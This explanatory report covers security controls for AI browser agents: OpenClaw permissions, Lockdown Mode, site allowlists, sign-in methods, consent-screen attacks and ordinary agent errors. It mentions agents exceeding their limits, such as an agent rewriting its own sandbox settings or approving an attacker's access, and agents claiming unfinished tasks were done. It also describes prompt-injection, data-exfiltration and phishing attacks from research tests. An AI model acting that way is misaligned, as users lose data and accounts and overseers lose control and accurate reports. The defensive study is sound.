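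Approving a person from the command line also makes them a command owner if nobody holds that role yet. A command owner can change the configuration, restart the Gateway and approve commands. An operator who sets up OpenClaw and approves a friend before themselves could hand over these powers by accident. In the graphical interface, ownership is a separate choice.

Device pairing connects a phone, computer or other machine to the Gateway. The user scans or pastes a setup code, whose token works once and expires after ten minutes. Over a secure connection, a phone gets full administrative access unless the operator selects "Limited access". Pairing a phone and approving its owner's Telegram account are separate steps.

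A paired computer can also run the agent's browser and carry out the browser actions that the Gateway sends. OpenClaw recommends this when the Gateway is on another machine. It tells operators to treat such pairing like administrator access and to switch off the browser connection when they don't need it.

### A public agent and a private agent

Suppose the dental clinic runs two OpenClaw agents. One answers patients' questions in a public chat, and the other manages the clinic's online diary for the receptionist. The settings below adapt the examples in OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*.

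| Setting | Public agent | Private agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Every session | Off |
| Browser and canvas tools | Denied | Allowed |
| Shell and file tools | Denied | Denied |
| Browser profile | None | Agent-only profile, signed in to the diary and nothing else |
| Who may send requests | Patients | The receptionist |
| Where it may send messages | The current conversation | The current conversation |
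| Access to the other agent | None | None |

If a stranger persuades the public agent to look up another patient's appointment, the agent can't do it because it has no browser tool. The private agent can still encounter hostile text, perhaps in a note that a patient adds to a booking. An attacker might use it to alter the diary, but the browser profile holds no login for the receptionist's email.

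The last row of the table requires the operator to change settings, because OpenClaw's defaults let agents on one Gateway read each other's sessions and exchange messages. The sandbox restricts the public agent to its own session and any it starts. The private agent is outside the sandbox, so it could still read the public agent's conversations, including messages from strangers. A hostile message could therefore reach the agent that has a browser. The operator can prevent this by limiting which sessions each agent can see and turning off messages between agents.

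OpenClaw recommends that any agent handling untrusted content should lack the tools for starting other sessions and sending messages to them, but its own example of a public agent allows both. The clinic should follow the recommendation.

Even in the stricter version, OpenClaw assumes one trusted operator for each Gateway and doesn't claim to keep hostile users apart on a shared one. For people who don't trust each other, it recommends separate Gateways with separate credentials, ideally on different computers or under different system accounts. Two Gateways would be better for the clinic, since its patients are strangers to it. Two agents on one Gateway make more sense for a family or a few trusted colleagues.

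### An agent that could change its own limits

All these settings work only if the agent cannot edit them, and until April 2026 an OpenClaw agent sometimes could. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) describes a flaw in the gateway tool, which at that time let the agent change parts of OpenClaw's configuration. A guard was supposed to protect the settings reserved for the operator, but it missed several, including the sandbox policy, the Gateway's authentication, the list of enabled plugins and the rules that keep the browser away from private network addresses.

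The attack required a model with access to the gateway tool to follow injected instructions. The model could then save changes that would outlast the conversation, so a hostile page that misled the agent once might have weakened the agent's restrictions for later tasks. An outsider couldn't use the flaw to take over the Gateway directly, and the advisory rates it medium severity, at 6.0 out of 10. The flaw affected versions before 2026.4.20. That release extended the guard to more settings and to each agent's separate rules.

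The original guard failed because it relied on its developers to think of every setting worth protecting. OpenClaw has since removed the tool's ability to write to the configuration, which is a more reliable fix because it also protects any settings the developers overlooked.

The separation is still incomplete, because an agent can ask a helper tool named "openclaw" to make lasting changes. In a restricted session a person has to approve them, but in a session with "Full Access" OpenClaw can make permitted changes without asking. To keep the settings out of the agent's reach, an operator should therefore deny this helper as well as the gateway tool. Companies can also set a list of permitted tools when they deploy the Gateway. That list applies to the model even in conversations that the owner starts, and changing it requires a restart.

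Claude Code applies the same principle to files that come from strangers. A software project can include settings for the coding agent, and one of those settings would connect Claude to the user's browser. Anthropic makes Claude Code ignore that setting, so the user has to turn on the browser tool themselves. Downloading somebody's project shouldn't be enough to turn it on.

### Lockdown Mode and risk labels at OpenAI

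OpenAI's Lockdown Mode combines many restrictions in one switch. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as an optional setting for people who face a high risk of attack, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

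OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what changes in ChatGPT:

- Web browsing uses only cached pages, meaning copies that OpenAI has already stored.
- Agent mode and deep research, which investigates a question across many sources, stop working.
- Users cannot let code written in the canvas use the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis or fetch images from the web.

The mode targets the last step of a data theft, which is sending the data to the attacker. An injected instruction in an uploaded file can still mislead the model, but the model has fewer ways to send anything out. OpenAI disables these features in code but acknowledges that data could still leak through connected apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques.

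The switch doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The list of restrictions doesn't mention the desktop app's built-in browser or the Chrome extension, so an administrator shouldn't assume that the switch controls them. In company workspaces, the administrator must also manage connected apps separately. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything an attacker might be able to see, since even an ordinary comment or calendar entry could carry stolen data.

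For company accounts, Lockdown Mode is a role that an administrator assigns. If another role grants a feature that the Lockdown role restricts, the restriction takes precedence, as a denial does in OpenClaw.

OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on features whose risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, most often because of prompt injection. The label doesn't disable anything, and it is unrelated to OpenClaw's elevated mode. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* gives the example of network access for Codex, where developers see an explanation of the danger on the settings screen before they turn it on. OpenAI offers labelled features outside its standard warranties, so a company that enables one also accepts more of the legal risk. OpenAI plans to remove labels as its safeguards improve.

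### Controls for Claude and Chrome

Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators enable the Claude in Chrome extension, the browser built into its Cowork agent, both or neither. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, one set of site lists applies to both. Anthropic recommends starting with a short list of permitted sites and expanding it later. Users can approve sites for themselves, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* states that they cannot override their organisation's block on a site.

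The extension is on by default for Team plans, and for Enterprise plans unless an administrator has already disabled it. For organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, it stays off until an owner turns it on. A small company on a Team plan may therefore have a browser tool available before anyone there has considered the risk.

Google extends a company's existing rules for employees to their agents, so an agent isn't allowed to open or export data that its employee can't. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes how Chrome Enterprise Premium checks the data that an agent moves and can block transfers of confidential material to public AI services. Companies can also control which extensions may read pages. Berschadski, who manages the product at Google, doesn't name the individual policies that an administrator would set.

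Matching the agent's access to the employee's prevents the agent from gaining extra access, but a hijacked agent working for a finance manager could still open everything the manager can. The checks on data transfers matter more in that case, because they can stop actions that the manager's own permissions would allow. A company that wants the agent to have less access than the employee needs a separate browser profile or tighter limits on the agent itself.

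### What strict settings cost

The dental booking shows what an operator gives up in Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT might read a stored copy of the clinic's page, but that copy could be days old and wouldn't reliably show which slots are free. With agent mode off, ChatGPT couldn't press "Confirm booking" either. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful, but that this is worthwhile for anyone handling sensitive data.

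The loss matters much less for other work. A lawyer who wants a summary of an uploaded contract doesn't need a live website, and Lockdown Mode still allows the upload. The clinic's public agent can also answer questions about opening hours without a browser if the operator includes the hours in its instructions. Operators can therefore keep the strict settings for most tasks and give a browser only to the agent that needs one.

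People with personal accounts can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which would let them make the booking and then return to the stricter setting. But Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, so an agent on the clinic's website may still be able to draw on personal details from earlier, protected chats.

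## What does a list of allowed sites prevent?

A list of allowed sites can stop a misled agent from opening an attacker's website, but the agent can still read hostile text on a permitted site and act on it there. Administrators can set such a list for Claude in Chrome. OpenClaw has a setting called `allowedHostnames`, but limiting which sites the agent can visit is not its main purpose.

### How the software checks an address

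A site list usually applies to hosts rather than individual pages. Suppose an agent asks to open `https://www.example.com/kettles?page=2`. The check might run like this:

1. The software parses the address, which means splitting it into parts. Here the protocol is https and the host is www.example.com. The rest identifies a page on that host.
2. It compares the host with the blocked patterns. In OpenClaw a match here is final, even if another rule would allow the host.
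3. It compares the host with the allowed patterns.
4. It looks up the host in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns a numerical network address. If that address belongs to a private network, the software refuses the request unless the operator has made an exception.
5. Once the page has loaded, the software checks the final address, because a website can redirect the browser somewhere else.

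The pattern `*.example.com` matches subdomains such as www.example.com and shop.example.com, but not example.com itself. OpenClaw tells operators to block both `example.com` and `*.example.com` if they want to block the whole domain, and Docker lists the two separately in an example for its agent software. Other products may treat the wildcard differently, so an operator should test both the main domain and a subdomain.

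As with lists of tools, a gap like this does more harm in a blocklist, which forbids the sites it names and permits all others, because the operator may never notice it. A variant spelling of a host name could also get past OpenClaw's blocklist before version 2026.5.26, according to *CVE-2026-53859* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

### Why browser tools block private networks

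The lookup in step 4 protects against server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to contact an internal address that the attacker cannot reach. The name comes from attacks on web servers that fetch addresses for their visitors, but with a browser agent, the browser sends the request.

Many internal systems have weak protection because their owners assume that only trusted people can reach them. These might include a router's settings page or a printer at home, or a company's staff database that requires no password on the office network. Cloud computers can often reach a metadata service, which gives programs details about the machine they run on and sometimes login credentials. If instructions on a hostile page lead an agent to open one of these systems, the agent could read the response and pass it on. The agent is again a confused deputy, but its authority comes from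 its place on the network instead of a cookie.

OpenClaw publishes a list of addresses for operators to block in their own network equipment. It covers the computer's own internal address, the ranges that homes and offices use, cloud metadata services and various reserved ranges. Such a list is easier to complete than a list of hostile websites, because internet standards define most of the ranges.

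Even so, OpenClaw's developers missed several special-purpose ranges. OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* reports that OpenClaw's page-fetching tool could contact them in versions up to 2026.2.21-2. The advisory rates this flaw as low severity because an attack also required something reachable in those ranges. The browser had a broader problem before version 2026.4.14, because its default settings could allow private addresses that operators would have expected it to block, according to OSV's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* (2026). OpenClaw now blocks them unless the operator opts in.

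### What OpenClaw's allowed-host setting does

OpenClaw's documentation mostly describes `allowedHostnames` as a list of exceptions to the private-network block. *Browser configuration* says the setting permits particular hosts while the rest of the private network stays blocked. *Browser troubleshooting* calls the entries "exceptions" and recommends them over opening the whole private network. For example, a developer might add "localhost" so that an agent can test a website running on the same computer. Neither guide says that adding a host keeps the agent off the rest of the public web.

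OpenClaw has also had a setting called `hostnameAllowlist` for limiting which sites the browser can visit. Comments in an older code change, *fix(browser): unify SSRF guard path for navigation*, describe it as a list of patterns for browser navigation, and `allowedHostnames` as a list of exact names, including ones that OpenClaw would otherwise block. One copy of OpenClaw's browser guide shows both settings, but OpenClaw's page on browser control risks shows only `allowedHostnames`, which accepts wildcards there.

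Two details suggest that `allowedHostnames` may sometimes confine browsing to the listed sites after all. The example on the page about browser control risks lists example.com, a public name that would not normally need an exception. Also, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35639 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) records that OpenClaw has refused unlisted host names under a restrictive policy since version 2026.4.10.

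An operator therefore shouldn't rely on `allowedHostnames` to restrict the browser to the listed sites. They can test their installation by asking the agent to open a harmless public site that isn't on the list. If the site opens, the setting isn't restricting the browser.

### Requests that skipped the check

The April change in version 2026.4.10 fixed a flaw in the DNS lookup. OpenClaw looked up a host name to check its address, and the browser then looked it up again to connect. The two lookups could return different addresses, so the browser could connect to a private address after OpenClaw had approved a public one. OSV's *CVE-2026-43582* (2026) rates the flaw medium severity, at 4.9 out of 10.

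OpenClaw also failed to apply the check when someone created a browser profile containing the address of a remote browser for the agent to control. It tidied the address and saved it without applying the operator's network policy. The address could therefore point to a private system or a cloud metadata service, and OpenClaw's routine status checks might later contact it.

According to GitLab's *GHSA-j4c5-89f5-f3pm* (2026), the flaw affected only installations whose operators had made the settings stricter than the default by explicitly forbidding private addresses for remote browsers. The advisory describes the severity as low, but its score of 5.4 out of 10 counts as medium and assumes an attacker who already has limited access. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.20.

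Two other flaws occurred when the browser moved to a new page after the first check. OSV's *CVE-2026-41912* (2026) reports that before OpenClaw version 2026.4.8, an agent's interaction with a page could lead the browser to a new address without the usual check. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62227* (2026) describes a similar gap when OpenClaw took a snapshot after the browser had moved to another page. OpenClaw fixed the second flaw in version 2026.5.26, so an operator needs at least that version to have all of these fixes.

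### Why a check inside the browser is not a firewall

OpenClaw warns that its browser checks intercept individual requests and are "not a network firewall". When an agent clicks or types, and for a short period afterwards, OpenClaw can stop a forbidden page or frame before the browser sends the request. Some redirects, pop-ups and background requests can bypass this protection, and OpenClaw may then detect a forbidden visit only after the browser has made it.

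Full prevention requires a control that all of the browser's outgoing traffic must pass through, such as a firewall or a proxy. A proxy is a server that forwards requests for other programs. It can look up each name and check the resulting address immediately before connecting, which reduces the risk of connecting to a different address from the one checked. OpenClaw advises against relying on a list of host names in a proxy unless the operator fully trusts the DNS lookup.

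OpenClaw's proxy setting routes ordinary web traffic from OpenClaw's own processes, but OpenClaw starts its managed copy of Chrome with a direct connection, according to the configuration guide. Sending Chrome through a proxy requires separate options, which strict mode rejects unless the operator also allows private-network browsing. A firewall around the computer or container avoids that conflict.

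NVIDIA's product NemoClaw puts this kind of control around OpenClaw. The company's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes a sandbox with a list of permitted destinations. The software intercepts requests to unlisted hosts, which the operator can then approve. The default list includes GitHub and Telegram, where an attacker can have an account, so operators who don't need those services should remove them.

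### A hostile review on an allowed site

Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder coffee filters from an online shop. The operator has a working allowlist with only the shop's host on it. The agent's browser is signed in to the user's account, which has a saved card and a delivery address. A stranger's review on the product page contains text written to make the agent send the delivery address to another website.

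The list permits the product page, which includes the review. A well-trained model may ignore the review. If the model follows it and tries to open the attacker's website, the software refuses the request because the host isn't on the list, so the attacker gets nothing even though the prompt injection worked.

A different review could try to make the agent do something on the shop's own website:

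| What the misled agent tries to do | Host it contacts | Does the list stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the attacker's website | The attacker's | Yes |
| Order a more expensive product | The shop's | No |
| Change the delivery address | The shop's | No |
| Put the user's address in a public review | The shop's | No |
| Send the address to a seller on the site | The shop's | No |

The last two actions could still give the attacker the user's address, because the attacker can read public reviews or register as a seller. The software can't distinguish any of these actions from the user's own order by checking the host, because product pages, account settings and the checkout are often on the same host.

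The operator can limit the damage in other ways, such as removing the saved card. Chrome's design sets new limits for each task, and can also let the agent read some sites but click and type only on others. That could protect the shopping account while the agent compares prices, but the agent still needs to click and type on the shopping site to place the order.

### How a web address can carry data out

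A request for a web page can itself give information away. If the address of a search page ends in `?q=filters`, the website receives the word "filters" as part of the request. An attacker can try to make an agent request an address on the attacker's server with private information in place of "filters". The server's logs then contain that information, even if the page is blank.

Loading an image or previewing a link can send data to an attacker's host in the background, so the user may not notice the leak, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). A list of allowed sites prevents this leak only if the software blocks the attacker's host before the browser sends the request. Checking the final address after the page has loaded is too late. A redirect can also get around the list if the link starts on an allowed site and the software checks only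 that first host.

An attack called ShadowLeak used web addresses in this way against ChatGPT's deep research feature, and OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. The Record reported that the attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, which the agent read when it worked through the inbox. The instructions were to find an employee's name and address and open a web address on the attacker's server. The researchers said the attack left no network-level evidence for a business customer, so a filter on the customer's own network would probably not have stopped it.

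Private data can also get around a browser's list of allowed sites through a chat app. PromptArmor, a security company, found that an agent could be tricked into replying with a link that contains private data. If the app fetches a preview of the link, the data reaches the attacker before anyone clicks. Rules for the agent's browser don't apply because the chat app requests the preview. PromptArmor says OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. Turning off link previews for the agent's messages removes this route.

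### Checking the whole address

Chrome and ChatGPT address this problem by checking the full web address as well as the host. According to Parker, a fixed rule in Chrome allows an address that the model has written only if the address is known and public. The rule doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

OpenAI uses an index of the public web built by software that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, ChatGPT checks whether that exact address is in the index. An address containing one user's private details is unlikely to be there, because the index includes only addresses the software found in public. If the address is missing, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user before opening it.

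*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a protection called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the agent is about to send something it learned in the conversation to a third party. Safe Url then warns the user, shows them the information and asks for confirmation. OpenAI applied it to page visits in Atlas and to searches and page visits in deep research. ChatGPT's canvas similarly uses a sandbox that can detect unexpected communication and ask the user for consent.

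These checks address leaks through URLs, but a public page can still contain a hostile review. An agent on the shop's website could also type the user's address into a review form without putting it in a URL. Some legitimate pages will also fail the index check, such as a customer's private order page, which shouldn't be in a public index.

An agent may still leak small amounts of data even when every address it requests is public. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests reducing these leaks by stopping an agent from requesting the same address repeatedly in one session. The article also warns that developers at OpenAI might not apply the protection to every feature because some may not know about it.

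### Allowlists, blocklists and failed tasks

An allowlist protects against new attackers better than a blocklist does. Anyone can register a new domain, and a blocklist can't include it until somebody identifies it as hostile. A blocklist makes more sense for broad searches, when nobody can predict which websites the agent will need. An operator can also combine the two, for example by allowing a company's whole domain but blocking its payroll site.

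There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how many tasks fail because of a site list. OpenAI argues that strict lists cause frequent warnings and false alarms, which can teach people to click through without thinking. Parker says Google expects to adjust Chrome's limits to reduce unnecessary friction. Neither gives a figure for failed tasks. In their survey of 128 papers, Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between an agent's flexibility and its security.

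An allowlist probably hinders some tasks much more than others. An agent that manages one clinic's diary may need only one host, so a short list would barely limit it. The shopping agent could fail at the checkout if the user's bank verifies the payment on a different host. An operator can find such gaps by running ordinary tasks and logging the requests that the software blocks. The operator then needs to decide on each blocked host separately, because adding them all automatically would allow any host the agent tried to reach.

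## How can an agent sign in without being trusted with the secret?

An agent can work in an account without seeing the password if the user or a password manager enters it. The account is still at risk, because a hostile page can mislead the agent into misusing the signed-in session.

Hiding the password is still worthwhile. An attacker who steals it can sign in from another computer, long after the agent has finished, and may get into other accounts that share it. In the dental clinic example, a hostile note in the diary might still lead the private agent to cancel appointments, but the agent couldn't reveal a password it had never seen.

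### Five ways to sign in

| Method | What it hides from the model | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The user signs in by hand | The password and any one-time code | The session, often for later tasks too |
| A password manager fills the form | The password and any one-time code | The session |
| Software replaces a placeholder with the password | The password in the text of the task | The session, and sometimes the password after the software types it |
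| The user copies cookies to another profile | The password | Every session that the user copied |
| The agent has its own limited account | The user's password and account | Whatever the agent's account can do |

OpenClaw's *Browser login* recommends signing in by hand in the agent's own profile, partly because automated logins often trigger anti-bot defences and can lock the account. An earlier version of *Browser login* told users not to give the model their credentials. OpenClaw now lets an agent type credentials its owner has supplied for a task, but advises keeping them out of the chat.

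With ChatGPT's agent, the user takes control of the remote browser to sign in, and OpenAI captures no screenshots during that time. As in OpenAI's cloud browser, the login may stay active for later tasks.

A password manager can do the typing instead. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from entering sensitive data itself and directs users to an integration with 1Password. According to 1Password, a login works like this:

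1. Claude requests a login for a particular website and can give a reason.
2. The 1Password desktop app shows the request to the user, who can approve it, choose a different login or refuse.
3. Claude stops reading the page.
4. 1Password checks that the page matches the website saved with the login, then fills in the form and submits it.
5. Claude starts reading again. If the submission failed, 1Password clears the form first.

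Claude learns the username and the name of the saved login, but not the password or one-time code. 1Password also removes its suggestions and prompts from a tab while Claude is controlling the tab. This should make it harder for a hijacked agent to misuse the password manager the way Comet did in the PleaseFix attack.

1Password discards its temporary copy of the login when the task ends, or after nine hours at most, but the website's cookie may last much longer. 1Password acknowledges that its guarantees don't cover what the agent does once it is signed in.

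### Placeholders and copied cookies

Browser Use, an open-source framework for building browser agents, gives the model a name such as "diary_password" instead of the password. The model passes that name to the software, which types the secret. The operator can restrict each secret to particular websites, and the software checks the address of the page or frame that will receive the secret.

Browser Use's *How to Authenticate AI Web Agents* claims that the agent never sees the actual credentials. According to the company's technical documentation, however, the framework removes known secrets from most of the text that the model receives but not from screenshots, and code written by the model can read the stored values. For its cloud service, Browser Use warns that placeholders "do not guarantee that the agent cannot see the value". In the University of Washington tests, some agents could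 also read masked passwords from the page's structure.

Placeholders keep passwords out of prompts and reduce the chance of typing one on the wrong site. They protect much less against a misled agent that can run its own code.

*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) describes a stronger design, in which the password manager puts a random stand-in on the page. The browser replaces it with the real password only in the outgoing request, after checking that the request is going to the right origin. Scripts on the page cannot access the password, and an agent reading the page would find only the stand-in. The design requires browser makers to add a new stage to the interface that extensions use.

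Copying cookies lets an agent skip the login form. H Company, which provides browser agents, explains that a vault supplies individual secrets, while a saved profile restores the entire logged-in state. That state may include accounts the task doesn't need, so the user should copy cookies only for the necessary sites. The copies need as much protection as a password.

### An account of the agent's own

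A separate account can limit what the agent does after it signs in. The clinic could give its private agent a diary login that lets it move appointments but not export patient records. The diary's server would enforce that limit even if a hostile note misled the model. This works only if the website offers accounts with restricted permissions.

An agent can also have its own email inbox for verification codes, as Browser Use suggests in its guide. The agent then doesn't need access to the user's inbox.

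The agent's own credentials still need protection. Okta's *Phishing the agent* (2026) reports a test in which a form on a mock website asked for an email address, and the agent also supplied its password, API key and GitHub access token. The agent ran on an "uncensored" model, so the test is weak evidence of how often mainstream models would do this.

### LoginTrap and fake login pages

Phishing tests show what can happen when an agent knows the user's secrets. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied fake login pages that collect private information. The attacker controls a copy of a real web page and the login page it leads to, but doesn't know the user's task, model or agent.

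The researchers copied 80 pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service websites. They paired the copies with 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information, and gave the agents made-up private details. Each agent could take at most five steps. An attack succeeded if the agent entered some of those details in the fake login form.

In the first experiment, Browser Use ran with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents went to the fake login page in 93% of tasks and entered private details in 86%. Once they reached the form, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most likely to continue, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left it incomplete or returned to the original task.

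The researchers also made nine attempts on each page, running each of three tasks three times. At least one attempt succeeded on every page with every model.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o ran in three agent frameworks: Browser Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern. Attacks succeeded 68% to 89% of the time. Guo and colleagues report that defences in the task instructions and the agent's general instructions, and a check on the agent's actions, reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them.

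These rates apply only after an agent has reached a fake site, and newer models might resist more often. The agents also had the private details in their instructions. A password manager that checks the site's address shouldn't fill in a password on an imitation site with a different address, though the researchers didn't test one. It couldn't protect a phone number or other detail that the user had put in the task.

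1Password's own benchmark tests models on tasks such as opening emails, retrieving stored credentials and filling in login forms. Safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%, and every model made at least one critical mistake, such as leaking a password. When 1Password gave the models a 1,200-word security guide, total critical failures fell from 65 to 2. Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, told Help Net Security that every leading model can identify a phishing page when asked. As with the injections that Chen and colleagues studied, agents sometimes recognised the danger and went ahead anyway.

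1Password sells protection for these logins, so it benefits from showing that agents need that protection. The improvement from the guide may not extend to other attacks, and a written warning worked much less well in a test of consent screens.

### How one click can grant lasting access

A consent screen lets a user connect an outside app to an account without giving the app a password. Most websites do this through OAuth, a standard for delegated access:

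1. The app sends the user to a page on the service's own website, which shows the app's name and the permissions it wants.
2. The user, who is already signed in, clicks "Approve".
3. The service gives the app a token, which lets it use those permissions directly.

The app no longer needs the user's browser or login cookie. Its access can continue after the agent has finished and the user has closed the browser, until the permission expires or somebody revokes it. Attackers already trick people into approving malicious apps, and an agent in a signed-in browser can approve one too.

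*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in Browser Use. In the first scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. Text on the page presented an access request as something to clear first, and the agent approved it on another site. In the second scenario, the user asked the agent to finish any setup tasks listed in a guide. The agent registered a webhook, which meant the service would send the account's future billing events to an address the attacker had chosen.

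Without a defence, the unauthorised action succeeded in all 73 runs (53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations). When harmless text replaced the attacker's, the agent attempted neither action in any of 92 runs.

The 100% rate depends on the attack's wording and the model. In a separate test with less direct text in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in four of ten runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Hossen ran the test service, which required no login and didn't ask for a password before an approval. A service that did ask might stop an agent that didn't have the password.

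### A warning and a check at the service

Hossen first tried telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that page text was untrusted. The attack still succeeded in seven of ten runs. On an earlier version of the pages, which labelled the attacker's text as untrusted and used standard OAuth terms, the same warning reduced successes to one in ten. Real attackers won't label their text, so testing with labels can make a warning look much more effective than it is.

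The second defence was a check in the service. Before the agent started, the service received a list of what the task authorised, such as a named app's access to a named account. It then rejected any request that didn't match. The agents tried to complete the attack in all 70 runs with this check, and the service blocked every attempt. It allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had explicitly asked for it.

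The result of zero in 70 was almost inevitable, because those tasks authorised no approval or webhook address. In a harder test, the account named in the task differed from the one on the page. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the service stopped it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight runs.

The attacker could still influence the agent's report after the agent was blocked. In 49 of the 53 blocked approval attacks, the agent's final answer listed approving the access as a next step. A user who followed that advice could grant the access themselves. Hossen recommends that the service send its decision directly to the user, rather than through the agent's summary.

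The check also blocks some legitimate work. If a user asks an agent to register whatever address a guide lists, the service rejects the registration even when the guide is genuine, and the user has to repeat the request with the exact address.

### Permission for one task

Hossen's check is a simple form of task-limited authorisation, in which permission covers a particular purpose and resource and ends with the task. OAuth permissions are usually broader. A bank can ask a user whether an agent may make transfers, but a user who agrees so that the agent can send $100 to Bob normally also lets it send other amounts to other people.

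In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that narrower permissions alone can't solve this because there are too many combinations of amount and recipient, and some amounts aren't known when the user gives permission. Their system, PAuth, instead has each service work out which actions the user's task requires.

The paper's example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The process would work like this:

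1. The user digitally signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the task into code, which ordinary software turns into exact rules. The model has no access to web pages, so a hostile page can't mislead it.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature that the agent cannot forge.
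4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and includes Citi's signed answer. Chase checks the signature, calculates the amount itself and makes the payment.

If a misled agent requests $301 or names a different recipient, Chase asks the user before doing anything.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks with imitation services for banking, shopping, travel and office work. It blocked all 634 requests that went beyond the user's task, meaning that it would ask the user about them. As originally worded, 71 of the tasks ran without interruption. The other 29 left out details or referred to another source, such as a file. After the researchers filled in those details, all 100 ran without interruption, so ordinary users would probably see more prompts than that result suggests.

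With PAuth, an agent can fill in details missing from a task and ask the user to sign the revised version. But a misled agent could insert an attacker's account number, and the user would have to notice it before signing. Every service involved also receives the full text of the task. PAuth is meant to leave no permissions in place after a task ends, but each service must still prevent an agent from reusing an approved request in another session.

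### What websites would have to support

For task-limited authorisation to work with browser agents, a website would have to:

- recognise when an agent is using a signed-in session;
- receive the user's authorisation through a channel that page text cannot alter;
- compare the details of each sensitive request with that authorisation;
- apply the check to every route, including buttons on its ordinary pages.

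The last requirement matters because PAuth checks calls to MCP tools rather than clicks in a browser. If a bank protected only its MCP tools, an agent could still make the wrong transfer through the bank's website. For tasks that involve several services, each service would also have to sign the information that the others rely on.

Neither paper names a public website that does all this, and Browser Use's guide says no sign-in system designed for agents is in wide use. Some of the parts exist, including an extension to OAuth that lets a request specify an exact amount and recipient, though each action then needs its own approval. Hossen also cites a September 2026 draft standard for describing an agent's permissions in a form software can check.

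A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both the agents and the applications, so it could add these checks without waiting for a standard. For websites that don't add them, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that holds the OAuth tokens and checks each request, although anyone who compromised it could bypass the checks. If the clinic rents its diary from another company, a restricted account for the agent is probably the closest substitute available now.

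## What goes wrong without an attacker, and do confirmations catch it?

Agents order the wrong item, write to the wrong person and act on outdated information even when nobody is attacking them. A confirmation, which requires the user to approve an action before the agent takes it, can stop such mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, its models asked for confirmation in more than 90% of the cases that needed it. But in studies, people checking an agent's work often missed its mistakes.

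### Errors in ordinary tasks

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives an early count of such errors. Operator was a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe:

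- an email to the wrong recipient;
- two cases in which the model wrongly removed labels from many emails at once;
- a reminder to take medication on the wrong date;
- the wrong item in a food delivery order.

The severity of an error can depend on when the user finds it. A medication reminder with the wrong date takes seconds to correct, but the user has to notice the mistake before missing a dose.

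Operator's model was based on GPT-4o, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often current agents fail. But agents still make the same kinds of error. Google warns users that auto browse in Chrome may put the wrong quantity in a cart, buy something without permission or report that it has finished a task when it hasn't.

An agent can also submit the same form twice. Suppose the agent in the dental example clicks "Confirm booking" and the clinic's server records the appointment, but the connection fails before the next page loads. The agent's new snapshot still shows the form, so it may click again and book a second slot. People make this mistake too, and many payment systems prevent it by giving each order a unique number and ignoring repeats. On a site without that protection, the agent should check the user's account for the appointment before trying again.

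*WAREX* (2025) added common faults to existing tests of web agents and found that the agents struggled, especially with network errors. Smaller models that read only text also had trouble noticing broken buttons and pages that hadn't loaded properly. There seem to be no published figures on how often agents place the same order twice.

### Pages that change after the agent reads them

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a fact changes partway through a task. The agent had to book a suitable clinic appointment using an imitation email account, calendar and booking site. After the site showed the agent where a session would take place, the software moved the session without announcing it.

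Claude Opus 5 made no correct bookings in 16 attempts when the review step gave it no extra information. A reminder to check the original page, with a link, raised that to two of 16. When the review step showed the current location, Opus 5 succeeded in 15 of 16.

OpenClaw's element references make a click fail if the button has disappeared. They wouldn't have helped here, because the button was still there and only the information behind it had changed.

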